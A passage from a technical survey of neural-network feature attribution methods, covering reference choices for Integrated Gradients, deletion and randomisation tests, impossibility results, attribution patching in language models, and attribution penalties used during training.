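*FRInGe* (2026) also starts from the network's predictions, defining the reference as a set of predicted probabilities. The user doesn't have to design a neutral image, but someone still has to decide which predictions count as neutral.

### A reference that the model learns to read

Language models can use several references besides the zero embedding. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four references for a model that measures how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. They replaced each word's embedding with zeros, the average of all the embeddings, the padding token or the mask token. They left the markers at the start and end of the text unchanged so that these would get no attribution.

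The average embedding need not correspond to any word. The padding token fills out short texts to a common length, and models usually ignore the positions it occupies, so they have little reason to learn what it would mean in the middle of a sentence. Some methods for dividing a reward among tokens still use it as the reference. There is a stronger case for the mask token in models like this one, which is built on RoBERTa, because RoBERTa is trained to guess words that the mask token has replaced. But that training masks only a small share of the words at a time, so a text made up entirely of masks is still unfamiliar to the model.

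*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* goes further and chooses the training method partly to make the mask token a good reference. The paper presents Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model with about 8 billion weights. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. No token in their ordinary training stands for missing information. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore text in which random tokens have been replaced with the mask token.

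For each block of text, the training program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with the mask token with probability t. The model then predicts the original tokens at the set M of masked positions, and training lowers the loss

L = average of (1/|M|) Σ −log p(xᵢ | masked text), summed over the positions i in M

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Since t varies from block to block, the model sees text with anything from almost no masks to almost nothing else. To predict well, it has to treat a mask as a position about which it has no information and rely on the rest of the text.

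After training, the researchers compute Integrated Gradients from the mask embedding T_mask to the embedding Tᵢ of each token in the prompt. With S steps, the score of token i for an output token is

scoreᵢ = (1/S) Σₛ (Tᵢ − T_mask) · ∇ℓ(T_mask + (s/S)(Tᵢ − T_mask)), for s = 1, …, S

where ℓ is the score of the output token before the softmax and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the embedding. The dot means that the program multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products, so each token gets a single score.

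The argument for this reference rests on a condition the paper calls validity. An attribution describes the effect of changing the input in a certain way, and validity requires that the model has trained on inputs changed in that way. Otherwise the measured effect may only show how the model extrapolates. The mask token meets this condition for replacing whole tokens, but zero embeddings and padding tokens in an ordinary autoregressive model do not.

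The paper also goes too far when it describes the path from the mask to the token as a series of states on which the model has trained. During training, each position holds either a real token or a mask, never a blend of their embeddings, so the model has trained only on the two ends of the path. Replacing one token at a time with a mask and measuring the change in ℓ avoids blends altogether and takes one additional run per token. The paper defines input attribution this way before it turns to Integrated Gradients.

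Integrated Gradients can give different scores depending on whether the tokens move from the reference to their actual values one at a time or all together. If one token moves while the others keep their actual values, its score is exactly the change in output from masking it alone, but the scores of all the tokens need not add up to the change from masking the whole prompt. If all the tokens move together, the scores do add up to that change, but each one may differ from the effect of masking that token alone.

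Masking a word is also different from deleting it. Masking "not" in "the film was not good" still leaves a position before "good", where the model may predict "very" or "not", whereas deleting the word gives "the film was good". The mask therefore measures the effect of hiding which word is there. If the rest of the text makes the word easy to predict, it gets little credit, even if the sentence would mean the opposite without it.

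Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so training it this way still produced a usable language model. The paper does not show that the mask reference makes token scores more accurate, because the interpretability measures it tracks as models grow concern human-readable concepts inside the model. Existing autoregressive models would need further training to get such a reference, and the paper cites earlier work that added masking during fine-tuning. Steerling-8B's training loss does not include attributions, so they are still post hoc, but the model has learned to process the reference they use.

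## Do the scores predict the effect of a real change?

Completeness doesn't guarantee that changing a high-scoring input would change the output a lot, although people who act on an attribution usually assume it would. In the saturation example with two inputs, each input gets half the credit, but resetting only one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The credits add up to the effect of resetting both. Experiments are needed to find out how well they predict the effects of other changes in a trained network.

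### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

Deletion tests replace the highest-ranked pixels of an image, for example with a neutral colour, and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. Picard and colleagues found that the result depends on what replaces the pixels. It also depends on how the network responds to images altered this way, which were not in its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this second problem is. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a standard image network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, which reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the original network must have failed mainly because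 the images were unfamiliar.

Their own test, remove and retrain (ROAR), has three steps:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the pixels in each image with the mean colour, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

The table gives this accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels deleted. A lower figure means a better ranking. Integrated Gradients used a black reference and 25 steps.

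| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Integrated Gradients, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |

Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets, whatever share of pixels was deleted. The signs of the scores seem to be part of the reason. The test deletes pixels with positive scores first, so the last 10% are the pixels with the most negative scores, which can be as informative as those with positive scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, so that only their size counted, the ranking became slightly better than random. The much larger gain in the last row came from averaging squared scores over 15 noisy copies of each image, which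 they could not explain.

They did not test DeepLIFT. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the retraining test to DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For both methods, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

One objection is that the attributions explain the original network, while the test measures retrained ones. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that the test therefore reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about which ones the original model used. An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining also illustrates this objection. Only 4 of its 16 inputs carry information about the answer. Deleting the other 12 first quickly lowers the accuracy of the original linear model, but not that of a retrained one. Hooker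 and colleagues conclude that deletion without retraining can make the worst possible ranking look good. But all 16 inputs also contain a shared random disturbance, and the original model uses the other 12 to cancel it out. Deleting them therefore does damage that model, while a retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the remaining 4.

The test also favours blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; latest version at a 2026 workshop). This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Deleting scattered pixels, which Integrated Gradients often ranks highest, therefore removes little information, while deleting a solid patch can remove a whole object. In the CIFAR-10 study, smoothing alone brought one method's result close to the best.

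The numbers above are now historical, but researchers still use the retraining test. Kim and colleagues used it for Spectral Integrated Gradients in 2026. A poor score may mean only that the attribution map is grainy.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attributions depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the attributions each time. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the attributions with those from networks trained on the correct labels. Attributions that explain learned behaviour should change in both tests.

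For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. When it did, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. The maps stayed similar when signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Guided backpropagation did worse, because its maps did not change even when all the weights were random.

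The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by that pixel's difference from the reference. Suppose a four-pixel image has values (0, 0, 1, 1), the reference is black and the model is linear. The weights (3, −2, 1, −1) give credits of (0, 0, 1, −1), and the random weights (−1, 2, −2, 1) give (0, 0, −2, 1). The signs flip, but both maps have nonzero credits at the same two pixels. A viewer who looks only for a recognisable shape could therefore mistake an untrained network's map for an explanation.

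*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT's maps also change when the weights do. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the data and the task. Even guided backpropagation passed when it used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing is also a weak result, since a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass. The test can identify a map that doesn't depend on the network, but it can't show that the scores predict the effect of a real change.

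### When credits do no better than guessing

Suppose that a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attributions can fail to answer questions of this kind, which concern small changes around the actual input. Their theorem has four assumptions:

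- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear, in a weaker sense than the axiom. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever a model does near the actual input, the class also contains models that do the same there and continue in straight lines of any slope further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.
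- The reference lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy the first two. The idea of the proof fits in a small picture of two ReLU networks with one input each:

A(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

B(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5)

```
1.5 |                 B           A
1.0 |           B           *
0.5 |     B           A           B
0.0 *     A     A
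    0    0.5   1.0   1.5   2.0   2.5
```

The horizontal axis is x, the vertical axis is the output, and a star marks a point where both networks have the same output. The reference is 0 and the input is 2. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1 between these two points, so every complete method gives x a credit of 1 in both networks. But raising x above 2 increases A's output and decreases B's, and someone who sees only the credit cannot tell which will happen.

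The general proof works the same way. For any two behaviours near the input, one can adjust the slopes further away until the credits match. Linearity extends the proof to models with many inputs, because such a model can be a sum of functions that each take one input.

"Guessing" here means answering without looking at the model. Someone who says "rising" 70% of the time, whatever the model, will be right about 70% of the rising models and 30% of the falling ones, and the two rates add up to 1. The theorem states that for any rule based on the credits, the guaranteed success rates for the two kinds of model add up to at most 1:

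specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Each rate is the lowest over all models of its kind, so the theorem rules out a guarantee that attributions will beat guessing. They could still do so on the networks people train in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the models a·xⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable references, the credit at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope in more than a quarter of these models. However, their proof omits a term, and the result can fail if the references do not have a mean of zero.

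Their experiments are more direct evidence. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values predicted about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient did much better on some tabular datasets, which makes sense for small changes. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

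The alternative is to run the model on the changed input. Running the two networks in the picture at x = 2.1 gives 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it this way. This takes many runs when many inputs may change together. For ten pixels that can each change by 5%, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of 1% on the output more than 90% of the time, provided that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

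*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for strongly correlated inputs. If a dataset records a person's height in both centimetres and inches, equally accurate models can rely on either column. No ranking of the two columns can then be faithful to every model and also stay the same when someone retrains the model. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave such inputs unranked relative to each other.

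### Real interventions in language models

In a language model, researchers can check an estimate against activation patching, a real intervention that replaces one internal activation with its value on a second, corrupted prompt. Attribution patching approximates the effect of this replacement. A common test uses sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name. Researchers want to know which attention heads (which move information between words), which MLP blocks (which process each position separately) and which connections between them produce the answer. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 of these connections, or edges, and exact patching takes a separate run for each.

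Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to all the edges at once, with two forward runs and one backward run. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v on the original prompt. Like any single gradient, it fails when the loss is flat at that point, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains. In an extreme case, the loss measures how far the output has moved from its original value. This distance is at its minimum on the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero, and so is the estimate for every edge.

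*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaced the single gradient with an average over several (usually five) blends of the two prompts' word embeddings. This method, EAP-IG, uses the path from Integrated Gradients but loses completeness, because it multiplies the average gradient by the whole change in u instead of following that change along the path. In the conductance example with hidden units x and x², the scores are ⅓ and ½, which add up to ⅚, although the output rises by 1.

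On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the effects of real patching, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP came closer to the true ranking of all the edges. EAP-IG did better on the few most important edges, which matter most for finding a circuit, a small set of edges that can do the task without the rest. On the task with Mary and John, circuits from both methods reproduced only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%.

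In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a benchmark for such circuits. For each method, they build circuits of ten sizes, replace everything outside each circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt, and measure how much the behaviour differs from the full model's. In the table, 0 is a perfect score.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
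| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Whole components, one gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Whole components, averaged gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

EAP-IG was the best method on average, though not on every task. On difficult science questions with Llama-3.1 8B, it scored 0.22 and EAP scored 0.18. Circuits of whole components did badly, probably because including one component brings in all its outgoing edges.

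Exact patching did surprisingly badly with Qwen-2.5, perhaps partly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each edge alone, and removing many edges together can have quite a different effect, so even a perfect prediction of single changes would not be enough to find a good circuit.

Newer methods have overtaken EAP-IG. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores through training, and in September 2026 it ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard for edges.

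In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured errors for single components, mostly attention heads, on 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Integrated Gradients here follows each component's own path from its original activation to the patched one. The last column adds a correction for curvature.

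| Model and task | One gradient | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | Curvature correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 3.30 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2, comparing years | 44.06 | 32.98 | 23.33 |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.71 | 40.57 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.78 | Too slow | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.19 | Too slow | 48.69 |

"Too slow" means about 25 days on one GPU per task. The large errors on factual questions are puzzling, because completeness implies that an exact integral along a single component's own path equals the effect of patching that component. The errors must come from too few integration steps or from a mismatch between the estimate and the intervention.

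The correction accounts for how the gradient changes by adding ½δᵀHδ to the single-gradient estimate, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For large changes, the program splits δ into smaller steps. In Pythia-410M, correcting in one step raised the error on the names task from 22% to 47%, while using five steps lowered it to 18%.

Some kinds of component are especially hard to estimate. *AtP* (2024) identifies two that a single gradient tends to miss:

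- Queries and keys, the lists of numbers that an attention head compares to decide where to look. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, the softmax has saturated and its gradient is close to zero.
- Components with large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, so that a small error in either can hide the component.

Zhang and Wang found that in Pythia-410M the unreliable estimates were concentrated in layers 11 to 15, which contribute most to the names task. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated words ranks 7th by its real effect but 27th by a single gradient, which underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. The curvature correction moves the head up to 12th. The error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than from the component itself. Correcting only for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function produced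 errors above 750%.

A large curvature term is also a sign that an estimate may be wrong. Zhang and Wang flag an estimate when this term is more than 30% as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, the rule caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those flags were correct. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead actually patches a small sample of components and uses the median error to correct the other estimates. Over many prompts of the same task, it also identifies components whose gradient estimates are consistently wrong.

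## Computing attributions while the model is still changing

The difference between a tenth of a second and ten seconds hardly matters when explaining one prediction of a finished model. But a training run may make hundreds of thousands of updates, and each one changes the function that the attributions describe. A method used during training therefore has to be fast enough to run repeatedly, and its scores have to stay comparable while the weights change. If the scores enter the loss, the program must also be able to differentiate them.

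### The cost of one training step

An ordinary training step runs a batch of examples through the network in one forward pass and one backward pass, which together make up a gradient call. DeepLIFT adds a forward pass for the reference and a backward pass with its own multipliers. The reference pass handles only one extra input per batch if all the examples share a reference, such as a black image, but it is as large as the batch itself if each example has its own, such as a shuffled copy of a DNA sequence. Integrated Gradients adds 20 to 300 gradient calls per example, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

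The cost rises again when training penalises the scores. An attribution penalty usually has the form

total loss = task loss + λ · Ω(attributions)

where Ω turns the attributions into a single number, such as the sum of the squared credits for inputs that the model should ignore, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used Integrated Gradients this way in a small network that detects toxic comments. Training took 1 minute without the penalty, 6 minutes with 10 integration steps and 30 minutes with 50. Later papers often cite this thirty-fold slowdown. It leaves out part of the work, because the program did not carry the penalty's signal back to the word embeddings.

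Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) used far more computation in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. They trained image networks so that slight changes to a picture would not alter its attribution map much. Before each update, they searched for a slightly altered copy of the picture with large Integrated Gradients scores, using the original as the reference. For handwritten digits, the search took 40 steps of 10 gradients each and the update took another 50 gradients, about 450 in total. More precise integration did not steadily improve the result. When they attacked the attribution maps, 67% of the 100 most important pixels stayed in the top 100 if the update had used 10 gradients, 71% with 50 and 60% with 100.

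### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the integral with random sampling. Their method, expected gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over references from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

E is the average over random choices of a training example x′, used as the reference, and a number α between 0 and 1, which sets the position on the line from x′ to x. A program estimates this average by drawing k pairs of x′ and α, computing the expression in brackets for each pair, and averaging the results.

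Completeness here means that the credits add up to F(x) minus the mean of F(x′) over the references, as they do when DeepSHAP averages over many references. This holds for the exact average, but an estimate from a few draws can be far off.

During training, k can be as low as 1, which adds one gradient call per step. The program takes its references from the current batch, so it doesn't have to load any. It pairs examples with references by shifting the batch one place. In a batch of A, B, C and D, B is the reference for A, C for B, D for C and A for D. For a larger k, the program shifts the list again. With k = 1, each training example serves as a reference once in every pass through the data.

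Erion and colleagues also tested the method's accuracy after training, with 200 references per input. On artificial data with correlated inputs, it beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 measures, usually by about 2%. The measures are far from independent, because they are all variations on hiding inputs in order of importance and all use the same dataset.

Another research group had reported that expected gradients was too slow for a set of skin images, and used contextual decomposition, a rule-based method that scores groups of inputs. Erion and colleagues repeated the comparison while training a whole image network and found that expected gradients was faster and used less memory. Contextual decomposition had been fast in the earlier work because that group had frozen most of the network and done much of the computation in advance.

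### When noise averages out

A single draw can be noisy. In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with reference 0 and input 2, the correct credit is 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the estimate is 2 half the time and 0 the other half.

A penalty can tolerate such errors because each update changes the weights only slightly, and errors on different examples tend to cancel out. Ordinary training relies on the same effect when it estimates the loss from a small batch. In tests by Erion and colleagues, attributions stabilized after 100 to 200 draws. One pass through the training data makes tens of thousands of draws even with k = 1, but they are spread across different examples and slightly different networks, so no single example ever gets an accurate attribution.

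If the penalty squares the scores, some of the noise doesn't average out. In the saturation example, the square of the estimate is 4 or 0, with a mean of 2, while the square of the correct credit is 1. The mean square equals the square of the correct credit plus the variance of the estimate. This does little harm when the model should ignore an input, since both terms are zero once it does. It matters more when the penalty compares credits with each other or with a target above zero. Multiplying two independent estimates removes the variance term but takes another gradient call. Erion and colleagues used one reference for images, 10 for gene data and all 100 training examples for a small medical dataset.

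Deleting a unit is different because later steps cannot correct a mistake. If a program deleted anything with an estimated credit of zero after a single draw, it would delete a useful input half the time in the saturation example. If it waited for ten zeros in a row, the risk would fall to about 1 in 1,000.

### One gradient instead of many

For hidden units, the cheapest score uses a gradient that training has already computed. Backpropagation gives the slope of the loss L with respect to every activation h. Multiplying it by the difference from a reference activation h⁰ gives a first-order estimate of how much the unit's departure from its reference has changed the loss:

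L(h) − L(h⁰) ≈ (h − h⁰) · ∂L/∂h

With a reference of zero, this is gradient × input applied to a hidden layer, and it has the same problem with saturation. If a unit's effect has saturated on most of the training examples, its score will be close to zero at most steps, so averaging need not reduce the error as it would for random noise. The same shortcut can be applied to whole penalties. Chen and colleagues show that keeping only the first term of the Integrated Gradients sum turns a version of their penalty into a penalty on the size of the gradient that uses no reference.

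Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, instead removed the bias from every layer so that one gradient is enough to compute Integrated Gradients exactly. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every sum by a positive number, so no signs change and the same ReLUs stay active. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, and gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero reference. For example, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) outputs 5 at (3, 1). Its slopes are 2 and −1 all along the line, so x₁ gets a credit of 6 and x₂ gets −1.

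Removing the biases lowered top-five accuracy on ImageNet slightly, from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50 and from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16. In ResNet-50, gradient × input differed from Integrated Gradients by an average of 94% with biases and 0.0% without them.

The method is more limited than it appears from these accuracies. A network without biases always outputs zero for an input of zero, and if it has only one input, it cannot learn a threshold such as 10. The exact result also holds only for a zero reference, so an input of zero never gets credit. Standard attention layers do not meet the conditions either, because doubling a softmax's inputs does not double its output.

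Hesse and colleagues compared expected gradients with the bias-free method as penalties on a medical dataset. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match the bias-free network, and did slightly better with more. In a separate speed test on ResNet-50, with two images per batch, a training step took 1.12 seconds and 14.57 gigabytes of memory with 32 references, and 0.0086 seconds and 4.21 gigabytes with the bias-free method.

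The table compares the work of computing the scores, without the additional work of differentiating them for a penalty.

| Method | Additional work per batch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate for hidden units | Almost none with a stored reference | Misses saturated effects |
| Gradient × input without biases | One backward pass | Works only with a zero reference |
| DeepLIFT | One reference pass, one backward pass | Needs a rule for each operation |
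| Expected gradients, k = 1 | One gradient call | Noisy |
| Expected gradients, k = 32 | 32 gradient calls | Slow |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calls | Slow |

### A reference that moves

DeepLIFT gets its reference activations by running the reference input through the network. These activations change as the weights change, so the program has to recompute them after each update, even if the reference input stays the same for the whole training run. Suppose that a hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and the reference input is 1. Its reference activation is 2. If an update raises the weight to 3 and the program keeps the old reference activation, even the reference input will appear to differ from the reference by 1, purely because the weight changed.

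Attribution scores from different training steps are not on the same scale. By completeness, they add up to F(x) − F(x′), which often grows as a classifier becomes more confident. If this total rises from 1 to 10 while one pixel's score rises from 0.5 to 2, the pixel's share falls from 50% to 20%. A fixed threshold of 1 would exclude the pixel early in training and include it later, even though it had become relatively less important. Dividing each score by the total gives comparable shares, but these become unstable when the total is close to zero.

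A change of scale can also lower a penalty without changing what the network relies on. Dividing every class score by 10 leaves the predicted classes unchanged but makes the differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions ten times smaller, which lowers a penalty on those differences. Erion and colleagues therefore divided each image's attributions by their standard deviation before applying such a penalty. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* uses attribution scores from an earlier, finished model, so their scale does not change during training.

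A running mean makes changing values steadier. After each step, the program updates a stored average m with the latest value h:

m ← βm + (1 − β)h

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old average to keep. A program can smooth the scores this way. It can also smooth a unit's activation and use the average as the unit's reference, as some methods for choosing units do. This avoids the reference pass, but the resulting scores may not satisfy completeness.

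Smoothing also introduces a lag. The table shows how much of the noise's standard deviation remains after smoothing, assuming the noise is independent at each step, and how long the average takes to catch up after a sudden, lasting change.

| β | Noise remaining | Steps to cover 90% of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 7% | 230 |
| 0.999 | 2% | 2,302 |

With β = 0.999, a unit that became useful 500 steps ago would still have a score close to its old one. A rule that deletes units with low scores could remove it soon after it started to contribute.

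### Differentiating an attribution

Lowering a penalty on attributions during training requires computing how each weight affects them. If the attributions contain gradients, this involves second derivatives, which measure how the output's slope with respect to an input changes when a weight changes. For F(x) = v · ReLU(wx) with wx above zero, the slope with respect to x is vw, so a penalty of (vw)² has derivative 2v²w with respect to w.

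The standard way to compute such rates is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991. It takes two passes, as explained in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019). The first computes the gradient with respect to the inputs, and the second goes back through that calculation to find how the weights affect the penalty. The program never builds the full table of second derivatives, which would have a billion entries for 1,000 inputs and a million weights, but it must keep the intermediate results of the first pass in memory. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) derived rules that take less time and memory than the automatic version in standard software.

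Chen and colleagues found that training became very unstable in deeper networks. They suspected that the second derivatives were the cause, but also considered that the networks' design might be unsuited to stable attributions. On handwritten digits, the ordinary loss was about 1 at the end of training, while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20.

ReLUs cause a less visible problem. Take ReLU(x − b) with b = 10, an input of 12 and a reference of 0. The exact credit for x is 12 − b, or 2, so its derivative with respect to b is −1. But a program that approximates the integral uses slopes at separate points. Each slope is 0 or 1, and a tiny change in b usually alters none of them, so the program computes a derivative of 0. Choosing the points at random gives the same error, however many samples are averaged. In a ReLU network, a penalty on gradient-based credits for a class score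 before the softmax therefore gives the biases no training signal, though it still affects the weights. DeepLIFT's credit here is a difference between two outputs, ReLU(12 − b) − ReLU(−b), which has the correct derivative of −1.

Liu and Avci avoided some of the second derivatives by treating the blends of word embeddings as constants. The penalty then changed the rest of the network directly, while the embeddings adapted only through the ordinary loss. They did this partly for speed and partly because they thought differentiating the blending step would break the axioms. The second reason is doubtful, because the attributions are the same whichever steps the program differentiates afterwards.

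For some penalties, a program can avoid second derivatives. Finlay and Oberman penalised the size of the loss's gradient, without using a reference, to make image networks harder to fool. They estimated this size by moving the image a short distance h in the direction of the gradient and dividing the resulting change in the loss by h. Training on ImageNet took only about 50% longer than usual. To penalise reliance on one input, a program can reset that input to its reference and penalise the change in output. This takes one more forward pass and ordinary backpropagation, but it misses reliance on an input when another input duplicates its effect.

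Applying the penalty to a hidden layer also reduces computation, because the attribution involves only the part of the network after that layer. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) represent a concept, such as an applicant's gender, as a direction in a hidden layer and penalise its squared attribution. They have used such penalties in language models with 7 to 32 billion weights.

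## Penalising a model for relying on the wrong features

A model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would return to hospital learned that asthma lowered the risk. Pneumonia is in fact more dangerous for people with asthma, but those in the training data did well because they had received better care. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) describe this case in *Right for the Right Reasons* and point out that explanation tools can reveal such mistakes but cannot correct them. Their method therefore includes the explanation in the training loss.

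In their method, an expert marks the features that the model should ignore. A_nd is 1 if the expert has marked feature d of example n, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

L = −Σₙ log pₙ(correct class) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where pₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k for example n, and the θᵢ are its weights. The first term rewards correct answers, the second penalises steep slopes for marked features, and the third keeps the weights small. The penalty uses only the gradient at each training example, so it has no reference.

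Ross and colleagues got the best results by penalising the slope of the log probabilities, and the two-class case suggests why. The slope of a probability p with respect to the score behind it is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure, so a penalty on it would almost vanish for the most confident predictions. The slope of the sum of the two log probabilities is 1 − 2p, or −0.98 in the same case.

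They tested the method on tiny images with two clues to the class. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could use either clue, but with ordinary training it always learned the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made it learn the top-middle rule. This took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included some of them.

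The method can also help when nobody knows which features are wrong. It trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients, and trains another network that is penalised for relying on them. An expert then chooses between the networks. On the tiny images, the second network learned the second rule, and a third, penalised for using either rule, did no better than guessing.

### From gradients to Integrated Gradients

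Liu and Avci replaced the gradient with Integrated Gradients and the marks with target values. Their penalty is Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)², where aᵢ is the credit of a chosen word and tᵢ is the credit it should have. They trained a toxicity detector on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. After ordinary training, the detector gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. When they trained it with a target of zero for words that name a group of people, the probabilities were 14.1% and 14.4%.

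Replacing all such words with one placeholder is simpler, but it lowered the network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed toxic comments and false alarms, from 0.728 to 0.607. The penalty raised the score from 0.728 to 0.752. With the penalty, however, the network also learns to ignore these words when someone uses them as insults.

Liu and Avci also tried a target credit of 1 for each word on a list of toxic words. This helped a lot when the network had only 1% or 5% of the training data, although flagging every comment with a listed word worked even better at those sizes. The network cannot always meet this target, because its output is a probability and so, by completeness, the credits add up to at most 1. Two toxic words in the same comment cannot both get a credit of 1 unless other words get negative credit.

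Chen and colleagues, who wanted attribution maps to stay stable when an image changes slightly, used the penalty

λ · max Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x, x′)|, over all images x′ close to x

where IGᵢ divides the change in the loss between the original image x, which serves as the reference, and the altered image x′.

The absolute values stop credits of +3 and −3 from cancelling. Without them, the credits would add up to loss(x′) − loss(x). Adding this to the ordinary loss with λ = 1 would leave just the largest loss(x′), which is the objective of adversarial training, an older method that trains on the worst altered copy of each image. The table shows results on photographs of flowers, in per cent. The last column is the overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after an attack on the attribution map.

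| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.76 | 0.00 | 8.12 |
| Adversarial | 83.82 | 41.91 | 55.87 |
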